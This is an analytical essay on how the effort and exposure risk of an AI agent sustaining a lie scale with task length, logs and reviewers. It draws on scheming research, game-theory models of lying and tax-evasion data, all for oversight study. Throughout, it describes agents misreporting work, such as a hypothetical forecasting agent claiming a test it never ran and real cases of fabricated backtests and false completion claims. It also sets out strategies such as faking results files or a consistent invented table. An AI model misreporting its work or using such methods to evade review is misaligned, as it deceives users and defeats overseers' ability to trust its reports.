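# How the cost of sustaining a deception grows with task length, stored records and the number of reviewers

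## What it costs to keep up a false account

Keeping up a deception means protecting a false story from anything that could contradict it. Psychologists have long studied how much effort this takes people. AI safety researchers now ask the same about language models, systems trained on text that write code, analyse data and report on their own work. The effort a lie takes and the chance that someone discovers it may both depend on how long the task runs, how much of it is recorded and how many people or programs review it.

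An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code runner. Suppose a retailer gives an agent several years of sales data and asks for a forecast, which takes forty steps. In step 3, the agent is supposed to test its forecasting model by hiding the last year of data, having the model predict that year, and comparing the prediction with actual sales. The agent skips the test, reports that it ran it and found an average error of 4 per cent, and goes on to step 4.

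The example is invented, but similar things happen in practice. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of real incidents, lists an AI that presented win rates, profit figures and specific dates from backtests (trials of a trading strategy on past data) and later admitted that it had never run any on the user's dataset. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs, and in about half of those runs they still claimed a complete review.

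The forecasting agent has given a *false account*, which is a set of claims that its author presents as a true report of what it did or found while knowing that at least one is untrue. In practice, it is hard to show that the author knew. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which an agent runs a set of software tests, one test fails, and the agent reports that all passed. The execution log proves the report wrong, but only the agent's reasoning text, where it has just written that the suite did not pass, is evidence that it believed otherwise when it reported. Without such text, Xiao, Wu and colleagues would consider the question of honesty inconclusive. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by counting any final response that the agent's own transcript contradicts, whatever the agent believed, so their rates include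 honest mistakes as well as false accounts.

If the agent had run the test, the log would contain the command that started it, the computer would have spent some minutes on it, there would be a results file, and anyone who repeated the test would get an error near 4 per cent. Each of these is a *checkable consequence*, something that would have to be true if the false account were true and that someone could compare with a record, another claim or the world.

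*Upkeep cost* is the extra work, memory and planning a deceiver needs to keep a false account consistent, compared with reporting truthfully. At step 3, the truthful report would have been "I did not run the test", which takes little effort. But the agent also skipped the work of running the test, so lying can take less effort overall than doing the work, as long as the upkeep cost stays below the effort saved. Smyth and colleagues suggest something like this as a possible explanation of their results, saying that hard or tedious tasks take more effort to finish while "merely claiming it remains cheap". They did not test this explanation, and their agents had hardly any upkeep cost because they made the claim in a final response and nobody questioned them afterward.

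*Exposure risk*, finally, is the probability that someone has found out the false account by a given time.

These quantities need not rise together. Suppose that by step 40 the agent has used the invented 4 per cent to choose between two models, recommend an amount of spare stock and write the summary for the board. The false figure now has more consequences that someone could check, but if nobody opens the log or repeats the test, the risk of exposure is still about zero. *Scheming in the wild* describes a similar incident in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, told users over several months about review queues, ticket numbers and 48-to-72-hour timelines for their proposed edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. No such system existed, and outside users had no queue they could inspect.

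The risk of exposure can also rise while the deceiver does nothing. The retailer may archive the agent's log and, a year later, buy software that compares reports with logs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* gives a similar example: genetic testing can expose lies told years earlier.

The deceiver may also work hard to reduce the risk. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a study of agents whose tools or files fail, describes agents that wrote a synthetic report and then read and analysed it as though it were a real source. The forecasting agent could likewise write a fake results file for step 3. A reviewer who opens the folder would then find the file they expect, but the fake also creates new evidence to check, such as the time the agent created it.

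Keeping up a false account can even become effortless. Xiao and colleagues point out that the memory-management software around a model may lose an observation, after which the model sincerely reports a mistaken judgment. If by step 30 the agent's notes hold only the line "validation passed, 4 per cent", it will no longer be lying when it repeats the falsehood, though the log will still contradict it.

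### What can grow, and how fast

Most obviously, the task can have more steps, and each later step may use the false claim, repeat it or leave it alone. Stored records such as logs, saved files and old messages can also accumulate. The most important are *binding records*, which the deceiver cannot alter unnoticed and someone can consult. There can also be more reviewers, human or machine. If a reviewer asks which months the agent held out for the test, the agent needs a *forced lie* to keep up its account, meaning a further false claim that an earlier one makes necessary. Ten reviewers who all read only the final summary will ask about much the same things, and may have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of falsehood that every reviewer of that sort misses, however many there are.

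As the task gets longer, records accumulate or more reviewers are added, the work of keeping up a false account of a test might follow one of three patterns. It stays nearly constant if no later step involves the test and the agent only has to stick to one sentence. It grows linearly if every progress note needs one more invented detail about the test. It grows combinatorially if each new detail has to agree with every earlier one. In that case, *n* details make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten details make 45 pairs that could clash and forty make 780. Three details can be jointly impossible even when any two are compatible, so counting larger groups gives even faster growth. A *cross-check* compares two claims or records to reveal a contradiction that is invisible in either alone.

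The same patterns can describe how the checkable consequences of a lie grow. They need more care when applied to the risk of exposure, because a probability cannot exceed one. The number of opportunities to catch the lie can multiply, but an opportunity adds to the risk only if somebody uses it.

A small calculation shows why how the effort of sustaining a deception grows matters more than how much effort it takes at first. The calculation assumes that honest work takes one unit of effort per step, and the table uses made-up figures for the effort of keeping up the deception.

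| Pattern | Assumed upkeep | Extra cost on a 40-step job | Extra cost on a 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 5 units in all | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear | 0.1 unit per step | 10% | 10% |
| Combinatorial (pairs) | 0.01 unit per pair of steps | 19.5% | about 500% |

The three cases are so similar on the short job that an experimenter who measured only forty-step tasks might not be able to tell them apart if the data had any noise. On the long job, lying takes either almost no effort or several times as much as the work itself.

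The pattern also affects how reviewers should spend their time. *Coverage* is the share of the work or record that receives any check. *Depth* is how thoroughly a reviewer examines each checked part, including the access and context the reviewer has. A review can have full coverage but little depth. Smyth and colleagues had agents review files, and in 17.8 per cent of the runs where the agent saw at least one line of every file, it saw less than half of the lines.

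### Why AI safety researchers care

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report written at Open Philanthropy, calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that training a model with baseline methods would produce a schemer, if the model was goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat more capable than humans. A schemer has to keep up a false account of its motives for as long as people can still retrain it or shut it down. If this takes much more effort than honest work, models may become useful before they can deceive reliably.

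People could do a lot with a period in which models can do long jobs honestly but can't keep up a lie throughout them. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a related "sweet spot", in which AIs are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the risks but can't yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures against them. He thinks it unclear whether we will benefit from one, especially for long. As far as deception is concerned, the length of the period depends on how the work of maintaining a lie grows. If it grows combinatorially, the gap between the longest job a model can do honestly and the longest one it can lie throughout widens as models improve. If the work stays nearly constant, a model that can do a long job can, more or less, also lie throughout it.

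Google DeepMind has published a similar formal argument in its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case holds that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own position as an AI under oversight) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have enough of one or the other. Two objections in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a six-person outside team, also apply to the hope that deception will be too hard to sustain. First, developers are working to build many of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on, because those abilities make products more useful. Second, severe harm may not require lasting stealth. The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost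 over $460 million in 2012 after a faulty code deployment sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. That was an accident, but a saboteur who needed to maintain a lie for only 45 minutes could do so with very little effort.

Carlsmith thinks deception is demanding because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, while people try to trap it with fake opportunities. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, say by planting a back door in code, it needs excuses and cover stories that stay consistent under scrutiny. Carlsmith observes that an innocent person can simply recall the night of the murder and recount it, while the murderer has to make up details and worry about every inconsistency, because he can't rely on what actually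 happened to keep his story consistent.

These burdens probably grow at different rates as a task gets longer. A model can reach the conclusion "do well in training" once and store it, a possibility Carlsmith mentions in a footnote, and that burden then stays nearly constant. It may have to check for an opportunity repeatedly, and that burden would grow roughly linearly. The burden of cover stories could grow combinatorially, but a schemer can do without them. Carlsmith compares two spies in the Manhattan Project, one who only feigns loyalty and one who sabotages the project. Only the first can act just like a loyal employee.

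Carlsmith has considerable doubts about how much these burdens matter. Deceptive strategies often succeed among humans, so the burdens can clearly be overcome, and they may be trivial for a deceiver far more sophisticated than its audience, such as an adult playing the bluffing game Werewolf with children. In his one numerical estimate, a model performs just under 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input and uses ten of them to decide to play along with training. That is about 0.1 per cent of the computation that could have gone into the task. A schemer can also have a simpler goal, which saves perhaps a millionth of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Carlsmith sees this as the main advantage of scheming but guesses that the extra computation outweighs it. He adds that both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as how much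 room for written reasoning a developer gives the model.

That estimate also addresses whether training would tend to weed out schemers, which is a narrower question than how hard it is to sustain a deception over a long task. It covers a single decision on a single input and leaves out the work of keeping a story consistent over forty steps while reviewers ask about it. The small figure is therefore weak evidence that sustained deception takes little effort.

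*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a later reply, concerns models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Its author guesses that the burden of extra reasoning does not matter for a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since training leaves such models plenty of slack. The author predicts with 75 per cent confidence that if such a model began its reasoning with a short stretch of scheming, a comparable amount of training would not remove it, even with a mild penalty on length. The post does not report a test of this prediction. The author's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold did fall from about 25 per cent to about 15, but for other reasons, among them that models pick up mostly benign habits of reasoning from human text.

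Developers can also make a false account harder to keep up. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computing power, making them plan in text that humans can read, and building traps that take more thought to detect. He concedes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

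## How contradictions multiply, or do not, as a task gets longer

A lie gets harder to maintain as a task gets longer if the deceiver's claims can contradict one another in more and more ways, or if the first lie keeps requiring new ones. Both happen on some tasks, but on others neither does, and a lie told at step 3 is no harder to maintain at step 1,000 than it was at step 4.

### Counting possible contradictions

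If any of the *n* claims in an account could contradict any other, the number of pairs that could conflict grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2. In most real accounts, each claim bears on only some of the others. The forecasting agent's error figure bears on its choice of model and on the spare stock it recommends, but hardly on its remark that the sales files came in two formats. If each claim bears on only four others, there are 2*n* pairs, because counting four for every claim counts each pair twice. If only one claim is false, and it bears on four early claims and no later claim depends on it, there are four pairs to keep consistent however long the task runs.

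| Claims in the account | Any two could clash | Each bears on four others | One false claim, tied to four early ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 200 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2,000 | 4 |

The column for all pairs overstates the number of possible contradictions, because two true claims can't contradict each other. If every claim bears on every other, one false claim among 1,000 creates 999 pairs that could conflict, and ten false claims create 9,945. All 499,500 pairs could conflict only if at least 999 of the claims were false. So for the possible contradictions to grow combinatorially, the agent has to keep making new false claims as the task goes on, and these have to bear on most of what it said before. If the agent lied once about one test and otherwise reported truthfully, the number of possible contradictions grows at most linearly with the number of claims.

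Counting pairs can also miss contradictions. Suppose the agent invents an error figure for each of the twelve months it claims to have held out. Any two of the figures are compatible, but if all twelve average 6 per cent, they contradict the reported error of 4 per cent. A reviewer would have to average all twelve to notice. The agent can easily avoid this contradiction by making up eleven figures and choosing the twelfth to fit the reported average.

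How likely any of these contradictions is to come out is a separate matter, since somebody has to see both halves.

### When one lie forces another

How many false claims a task ends up with depends on how many forced lies each lie brings with it. Call the average *r*. The original lie forces *r* others, each of those forces *r* more, which makes *r*² in the second round, and so on. The expected total is

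*S* = 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

Multiplying *S* by *r* gives the same sum without the leading 1, so *rS* = *S* − 1 and *S* = 1/(1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.5, the liar tells two lies on average, counting the original, and at *r* = 0.9 it tells ten. When *r* is 1 or above, the sum grows without limit.

The difference between an *r* below 1 and an *r* above 1 takes a while to show. With *r* at 0.9, the expected total is about 7 after ten rounds and 9 after twenty. With *r* at 1.2, it is about 32 after ten rounds and 225 after twenty.

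These are averages, and individual lies can turn out very differently. Suppose each lie forces two more with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, so that *r* is 1.2. The probability *q* that a lie eventually stops generating others, directly or indirectly, satisfies *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*². The relevant solution is 2/3, even though the expected number of lies grows without limit. A deceiver could therefore get away with many lies and underestimate the risk of lying.

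A longer task need not change any of this. If *r* stays at 0.9, one lie leads to about ten whether the task has 1,000 steps or 100,000. If the agent also tells an unforced lie every hundred steps, the total grows linearly, to about 100 in 1,000 steps. But *r* may depend on the length of the task. Suppose each existing lie has a 2 per cent chance of forcing a new one at every later step. On average, one lie becomes 2.2 after 40 steps (1.02 to the 40th power), which is hardly noticeable, but about 1,000 by step 350. The growth has to stop eventually, since an agent can't tell more lies than it makes claims. By then nearly everything it says on the subject would be false, and the combinatorial count of pairs would apply after all.

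How much contradictions multiply therefore depends largely on whether later steps keep going back to old claims. In much ordinary work they probably don't, because a step typically uses the results of the last few steps and a short summary of the rest. If nobody asks about an old false claim, the deceiver doesn't need to tell more lies to support it.

In the running example, the agent said at step 3 that its forecasting model had an average error of 4 per cent. Later it has to choose between two models, so it needs an error for the other one and invents 6 per cent, which is a forced lie. Its recommendation on spare stock is unsound because it relies on the false figure, but the agent can work it out correctly from that figure without making up anything new. The summary for the board merely repeats the 4 per cent. If a manager asks which months the agent held out, the answer is already in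 the instructions (the last year), so the agent has nothing to invent or remember. If the manager asks which month had the largest error, the agent has to invent an answer, say December at 9 per cent, and if the manager asks why, it has to invent a reason, say a promotion that the model did not account for.

That makes four lies, three of them forced, or 0.75 forced lies per lie. Any chain that stops at *N* lies contains *N* − 1 forced ones, so its average is always below 1, whatever would have happened if the manager had kept asking. The 0.75 therefore doesn't show that *r* is below 1. Estimating *r* would require watching many lies under the same amount of questioning and counting how many further lies each one forced.

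The agent can also keep *r* down by being vague. "The model did well in validation" commits it to much less than "the average error was 4 per cent over twelve months". But withholding details can also lead to more lies. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who explains an absence as a business trip. Asked what the trip was about, the liar tries to end the questions by saying it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. The other person is delighted that the liar was included and offers to call his boss to say thank you, so the liar has to say that the boss is out of the office. Each lie in this dialogue forces one more, so *r* is 1, and the chain continues for as long as the other person keeps talking.

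Yudkowsky writes that "Not all lies spin out of control" and says only that it occasionally happens. He also distinguishes between the connections that exist and those that anyone could notice. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, with an acceleration of about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but no astronomer will ever learn from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. Far fewer connections are noticeable, which is a reason to expect most accounts to fall closer to the middle column of the table than to the column for all pairs. His main claim is that people underestimate even the noticeable ones, but his examples don't show how often one lie forces another. One reader commented that he enormously overstates how difficult it is to lie well. Another thought that many lies succeed because the people who hear them don't care.

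### Questions that a liar cannot see through

Even a deceiver who needs only a few lies has to find ones that are consistent with each other. How hard this is depends on the questions and on how well the deceiver understands what a good set of answers looks like. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) models this problem mathematically. An examiner asks yes-or-no questions and can't verify any of the answers. Some types of people deserve to pass, and the examiner accepts a set of answers only if an honest person of one of these types would have given it. A liar ignores the truth and tries to pass.

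The liar doesn't know which sets of answers pass, but it notices certain regularities in them. Its *rank* measures how complicated these regularities can be. A liar of rank 0 notices only when all passing sets give the same answer to a question. A liar of rank 1 also notices when the answer to one question determines the answer to another, and a liar of rank 2 also notices when two answers together determine a third. The liar then chooses at random among the sets of answers that fit every regularity it has noticed.

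In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, an examiner wants scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. The examiner could ask directly about each field. Four of the eight possible sets of answers pass, those with at least two yeses. A liar of rank 0 sees no pattern and passes half the time. A liar of rank 1 notices that successful candidates who deny an interest in one field always claim the other two. That pattern fully describes the passing answers, so this liar always passes.

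The examiner could instead ask whether the candidate knows each of three books: *Sex and Reason*, by a leading figure in law and economics; *The Book Club Murder*, by a scholar who works between law and history; and *Which Road to the Past?*, by an economic historian. The example assumes that scholars know a book if and only if they are interested in both of its fields. Someone interested in all three fields says yes three times, and someone interested in two says yes once. Knowing the answer to one question now doesn't help predict the answer to any other.

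| Chance that the liar passes | Direct questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rank 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rank 2 | 1 | 1 |

No two answers about the books can contradict each other, so a count of contradictory pairs would be zero. The questions still expose the rank-1 liar half the time, through a contradiction among three answers.

The examiner can lower the liar's chance of passing further by adding four questions to the three about books, one for each acceptable type, that only that type would answer with yes. The rank-1 liar notices that a yes to any of these four determines every other answer, but does not notice that it has to say yes to one of them. So it chooses among twelve sets of answers. Four of them pass, and the other eight fail because they answer no to all four added questions, whatever they say about the books. The liar's chance of passing is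 1/3, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no questionnaire can make it lower when there are four acceptable types.

The liar's chance of passing falls as the examiner accepts more types, because a larger set of acceptable types gives the examiner more room to choose questions whose answers show no simple pattern. The rank-1 liar always passes when there are two acceptable types, but the best questionnaire reduces its chance to 3/4 with three types and 1/3 with four. When the number *n* of acceptable types is large enough, the examiner can find a questionnaire *Q* in which a liar of any given rank sees no regularity. The liar then guesses blindly among 2^|*Q*| sets of answers, where |*Q*| is the number of questions, and passes with probability *n*/2^|*Q*|. Each further question of this kind halves that probability. With 100 acceptable types and twenty such questions, it is about 1 in 10,000.

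This result strongly favours the examiner, but it depends on the liar's rank staying fixed. If there are *n* acceptable sets of answers, a liar of rank *n* − 1 passes every questionnaire, however long, because at most *n* − 1 well-chosen questions are enough to tell those sets apart. Anyone who sees how the remaining answers depend on those questions can fill in the rest. Small differences in rank can also matter a great deal. If there are ten acceptable types and the examiner asks about every possible type in turn ("are you this one?"), the rank-0 liar passes about 1 per cent of the time and the rank-1 liar about 91 per cent.

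More questions don't always help the examiner either. Suppose the examiner of scholars asks whether the candidate is interested in both law and economics, then asks one question about each of the two acceptable types this leaves out. A candidate passes by answering yes exactly once. The rank-1 liar knows that it can't say yes twice but thinks three noes might pass, so it passes three times in four. Now suppose the examiner also asks whether the candidate is interested in all three fields. This splits one passing set of answers into two, but there is still only one failing set that the liar might choose, so its chance of passing rises to 4/5. A retailer's follow-up question can likewise be useless, or worse, if either answer would satisfy the retailer.

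Whether this carries over to a language model depends on Glazer and Rubinstein's explicit assumption that a liar can detect patterns in successful answers but can't copy a successful set of answers whole. They compare the liar to a gatecrasher who has noticed that everyone in a white uniform wears a navy emblem, but couldn't reproduce what any one guest is wearing. A language model has probably read many real validation reports and may be able to imitate one from start to finish. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a liar who could do that would always pass.

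### Starting from the truth

Unlike the liar in *Complex Questionnaires*, who abandons its true situation altogether, the forecasting agent uses real sales data and a real forecasting model, and changes only what it has to. Two years before that paper, Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) modelled a liar more like this agent in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*. In their model, the listener announces the conditions in advance as a list of if-then rules. A speaker whose true answers break a rule changes the answer that the rule disallows and checks whether the new set satisfies all the rules. If it doesn't, the speaker goes back to the true answers and tries another rule. If nothing works, the speaker tells the truth.

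Such a liar relies on the rules for guidance, so their wording matters. The paper opens with a man who wanted to get into a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him she was only admitting people whose friends were already inside, so he said his friend was inside. He remarked that if she hadn't told him the rule, he wouldn't have known which lie to tell.

In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants to select people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to each of three scenarios. If the rules require the second and third answers to match the first, everyone can pass, because anyone can see what to change. If they require the second to match the first and the third to match the second, six of the eight possible types of people pass, though only two deserve to. A third set of rules arranges the scenarios in a circle and requires that whenever two neighbouring answers differ,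 the next answer around the circle match the later of the two. The same answers satisfy all three sets of rules, but only the two deserving types pass under the third.

To see why, take a speaker who is positive about the first scenario only. The second answer breaks a rule, so the speaker changes it to positive. The first answer now breaks a rule, and changing it makes the third break one. After six changes the speaker is back at the original answers. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies". Each correction forces one more, so *r* is 1 and the chain never ends. They prove that a listener can let all deserving speakers pass by telling the truth and stop all others if and only if the undeserving types are connected so that each can be led into a circle.

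They also ran an online experiment with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. The participants said whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day. Then they saw six rules that their answers had to satisfy to enter a lottery for $100. They were told to assume that nobody could verify the answers, and they answered again. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied the rules.

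| Participant's original answers | Number of people | Gave answers that passed | Median time of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already satisfied the rules | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Failed, but the rules pointed to a lie that would pass | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Failed, and the rules pointed to a lie that would also fail | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

People found it much harder to produce a good lie when they could not reach one by correcting the truth one rule at a time. The success rates exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because about a third of the people in the last two groups repeated their original answers, and some of them may have been unwilling to lie rather than unable to. The response times are better evidence, since they come only from people who succeeded. Still, the lie consisted of only three answers, and 36 per cent of the people whom the rules misled succeeded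 in a little over five minutes.

### Worst cases and ordinary lies

*A Model of Persuasion with a Boundedly Rational Agent*, an early draft by Glazer and Rubinstein (2011), compares looking for a "perfect lie", a story that fits, to solving a system of equations. Morton Kamien and Eitan Zemel had already treated lying as a computational problem in a 1990 manuscript, *Tangled Webs: A Note on the Complexity of Compound Lying*. According to Glazer and Rubinstein, the manuscript reinterprets a theorem that Stephen Cook published in 1971.

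Cook's theorem is about the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Cook proved that this problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method of finding one in every case would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In the case of lying, the letters are the yes-or-no facts of the story, and the conditions are what the audience already knows about how such facts fit together. A choice that satisfies every condition is a story without contradictions. Ten facts allow 1,024 possible stories, and forty allow about a trillion. An honest person doesn't need to search for a consistent story, because what actually happened satisfies every condition.

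Kamien and Zemel's argument proves that, if P is not equal to NP (the standard conjecture that such problems have no fast general method), no fast method finds a consistent false story in every case. This result concerns the worst cases, and the cases that deceivers actually meet may be easier. Sudoku is similar. In an exchange with Koenig in *American Scientist*, Brian Hayes wrote that the worst-case difficulty of solving Sudoku puzzles seems to grow exponentially with their size. But people routinely solve the puzzles printed in newspapers.

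There are good reasons to expect most lies to be easy cases. If every possible contradiction is between just two yes-or-no claims, a fast method always finds a consistent set of answers or shows that none exists, even when all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 claims must be considered. The problem becomes hard in general only when a condition can involve three claims at once. It is also easy when the connections between claims form a tree with no loops, because the liar can settle one claim after another without revisiting any. Finally, a deceiver who can see that a story will be hard to fit to the known facts can tell a different one or keep quiet.

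Computer scientists have proved similar results about finding the most effective lie, rather than just a consistent one. In *Honest Signaling in Zero-Sum Games Is Hard, and Lying Is Even Harder*, Aviad Rubinstein (2017) considers an informant who sees the true state of a two-player game and wants one player to win. The informant promises to report by one rule and secretly follows another. If the favoured player's winnings can range from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the problems in Cook's class) to find a pair of rules guaranteed to come within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best result, where *n* measures the size of the game. That margin is almost the whole range, so in the worst case even a remotely good lie is hard to find. Similarly, *Deception through Half-Truths* (2019) shows that, unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee a half-truth within even a polynomial factor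 of the best one.

Rubinstein introduces his problem with a mechanic who inspects a used car for a buyer while secretly favouring the seller. The mechanic promises to report any problem found within an hour, but always reports that the car is in excellent condition. Rubinstein calls this best strategy very simple, and it stays just as simple for the thousandth car. He constructed the hard games for his proof by building a hard puzzle into the players' choices.

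The mechanic's lie is easy partly because, in the model, the buyer has to believe the report and the game is played only once. Rubinstein notes that if the game were repeated infinitely often, one would expect the players to stop believing the informant. A mechanic whose customers compared the reports they received would need something better than "excellent condition" every time. The forecasting agent is in much the same position as the mechanic as long as nobody asks it questions, but its position becomes harder when the retailer tracks how accurate its forecasts are.

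### Imagining a single coherent world

All these results treat the liar as someone who assembles a story from separate answers. The main objection to combinatorial growth is that a deceiver can instead imagine one coherent world in which the lie is true and base every answer on it. Like an honest person's answers, these agree with one another because they all describe one state of affairs. The deceiver never has to compare two of them, so it doesn't matter whether there are 45 pairs or 499,500.

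In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein model a liar who looks only at patterns in the answers. They acknowledge that if the liar could reason back from the answers to the kinds of people who give them, it could probably work out whom the examiner wants and respond as one of them. A complex questionnaire therefore protects against lying only if the liar can't do this. That assumption is doubtful for a language model, which can write in the voice of an invented person for pages.

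The forecasting agent might need only a few lines of code to imagine such a world. It could take the real sales for the last year, change each month's figure by a random amount so that the changes average 4 per cent, and save the result as the model's predictions. It could then use this table to answer which month was worst, whether the model tended to predict too much or too little, and what a chart of the errors looks like. Two hundred questions would take two hundred lookups, just as they would for an agent that had run the test. To maintain the deception, the agent would only have to make the table once and keep it available. This is the nearly constant pattern, and on a long task it takes much less effort than the combinatorial one.

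The agent can use the table to answer questions about the errors, but not about how long the test took or why the model did badly in March. It may have to invent more facts as new kinds of question come up, and each has to fit the rest. A reader of *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, whose hobby is making up false but internally consistent pictures of reality, commented that there is always some fact one didn't think of. The agent might also lose the table and make another that doesn't match. But these difficulties grow with the number of different subjects the questions touch, which grows much more slowly than the number of pairs.

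The more serious limit is that a coherent imagined world can still be false. If the retailer runs the test itself and gets an average error of 11 per cent, the consistency of the agent's twelve invented errors won't help it. Imagining a world can keep a liar's claims from contradicting one another, but not from contradicting facts that the liar didn't invent and can't change. A lie close to the truth can conflict with few such facts. The forecasting agent, for example, has to invent only the results of one test. A false alibi is harder, because it has to fit train times, weather and the movements of other people, all of which others know independently. Finding a story that fits can then be a hard puzzle of the kind in Kamien and Zemel's manuscript, and a vivid imagination won't necessarily solve it.

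### The investigator's combinations

The combinations can also burden the person trying to discover the lie. In *So Many Ways to Lie*, Moore and Reynolds consider an intelligence analyst who has several pieces of evidence and doesn't know which of them an adversary has planted. Each piece could be in one of several states, such as true or deceptive, and they show that the complexity of the problem grows as the product of the numbers of states. If each of ten reports could be true, mistaken or invented, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. With twenty reports, there are about 3.5 billion. No analyst can consider them all, so Moore and Reynolds offer rules of thumb for reducing them to a manageable number.

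The deceiver knows which of its claims are false, so it doesn't have this problem. A longer account with more claims may therefore favour the deceiver, if the reviewer has only the claims themselves and must judge which combination of them is most believable. A retailer that suspects something is wrong with a report of twenty figures, but can only reread it, is in roughly the analyst's position. If the retailer can instead test each figure separately, by rerunning a calculation or looking in the log, it needs twenty checks.

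## When stored records make a lie harder to sustain

The forecasting agent can invent a table of monthly errors and answer every question from it, but it can't add a test that never ran to the retailer's command log. A stored record limits a liar in this way only to the extent that it existed before the liar needed to lie, someone else holds it, its errors don't depend on the liar, and people read it.

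### What the agent's records can prove

The software that runs the agent's commands logs each one as it runs. By the time the agent reports on step 3, the log already lacks the test, and the agent had no chance to make that part of the log fit a lie. The agent can, however, write a fake results file later, say at step 21.

The date of that file can expose the agent if the agent can't change the file's history. Version-control software stores each saved version of a file with its date and author. If the only copy of this history is on the machine where the agent works, the agent may be able to rewrite it, including the dates. If each version goes straight to a server where the agent can add files but not change old ones, the agent will have to explain why the results of step 3 first appeared at step 21.

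Tool outputs can mislead even when the program works correctly, because the agent chooses the program's input. Suppose the agent trains its forecasting model on all the data, including the last year, and then measures the error on that same year. The program correctly calculates a low error, and the log contains a real command with a real result. But the result misleads the retailer in the agent's favor, because the retailer wanted to know how well the model predicts sales outside its training data. The retailer's till records also contain errors, but the agent can't choose which ones.

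The retailer also looks at its till records every week anyway, to reorder stock. Hardly anyone opens a command log without already suspecting something.

| Record | Existed before the agent needed to lie | Someone else holds it | Errors independent of the agent | People read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command log kept by the retailer's software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| File history on the agent's machine | Only for older files | No | No | Rarely |
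| Output of a test that the agent set up | No | Sometimes | No | If the report quotes it |
| Next year's sales | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Next year's sales make the agent's lie harder to sustain because the agent can neither foresee nor change them. But they are weaker evidence than the log. If sales differ from the forecast by 11 per cent, the agent may have lied about the test, or it may have run an honest test before an unusual year.

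The log also has a weakness, because its evidence against the agent is a missing entry, which the log itself may have lost. Suppose it loses one command in twenty. If a test takes one command, an honest agent's test would be missing 5 per cent of the time, while a test that a lying agent never ran would always be missing, so finding no test multiplies the odds of a lie by twenty. A real test usually takes several commands, such as one to train the model, one to make the predictions and one to compare them with sales. If the log loses commands independently, it loses all three only once in 8,000 cases. If it loses them in blocks, for instance whenever a machine restarts, it may lose all three in close to one case in twenty.

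How much a large archive adds to the risk of exposure depends on how people read it. Suppose a hundred stored records each contradict the agent's report. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being read, the chance that someone reads at least one is 63 per cent. But people often read archives all at once, after something has gone wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an investigation that opens all hundred, the risk of exposure is 1 per cent, the same as with a single record, although the extra records make the investigation more conclusive.

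Stored records can also make lying easier. Someone who lies in conversation has to remember what they told whom, but an agent that can search its own transcript can look it up.

### Income that someone else reports

Tax returns make it possible to compare lies that a binding record would contradict with lies that no such record would. In Denmark, employers and banks tell the tax authority what they have paid each person, and the authority enters these figures on the return before the taxpayer sees it. Taxpayers report some other income themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on over 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest.

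The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected the income that third parties reported.

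Many of these taxpayers were willing to cheat where nobody else had a record, which gives a fairly clear answer to the title's question of whether people are unwilling or unable to cheat. Self-employed people may have a different attitude to tax from employees, and they were not randomly assigned to self-employment. But the recipients of the letters were chosen at random, and the threat changed only the entries that no third party had filled in. The most likely explanation is that third-party reporting had already removed nearly all the evasion that a threat could remove.

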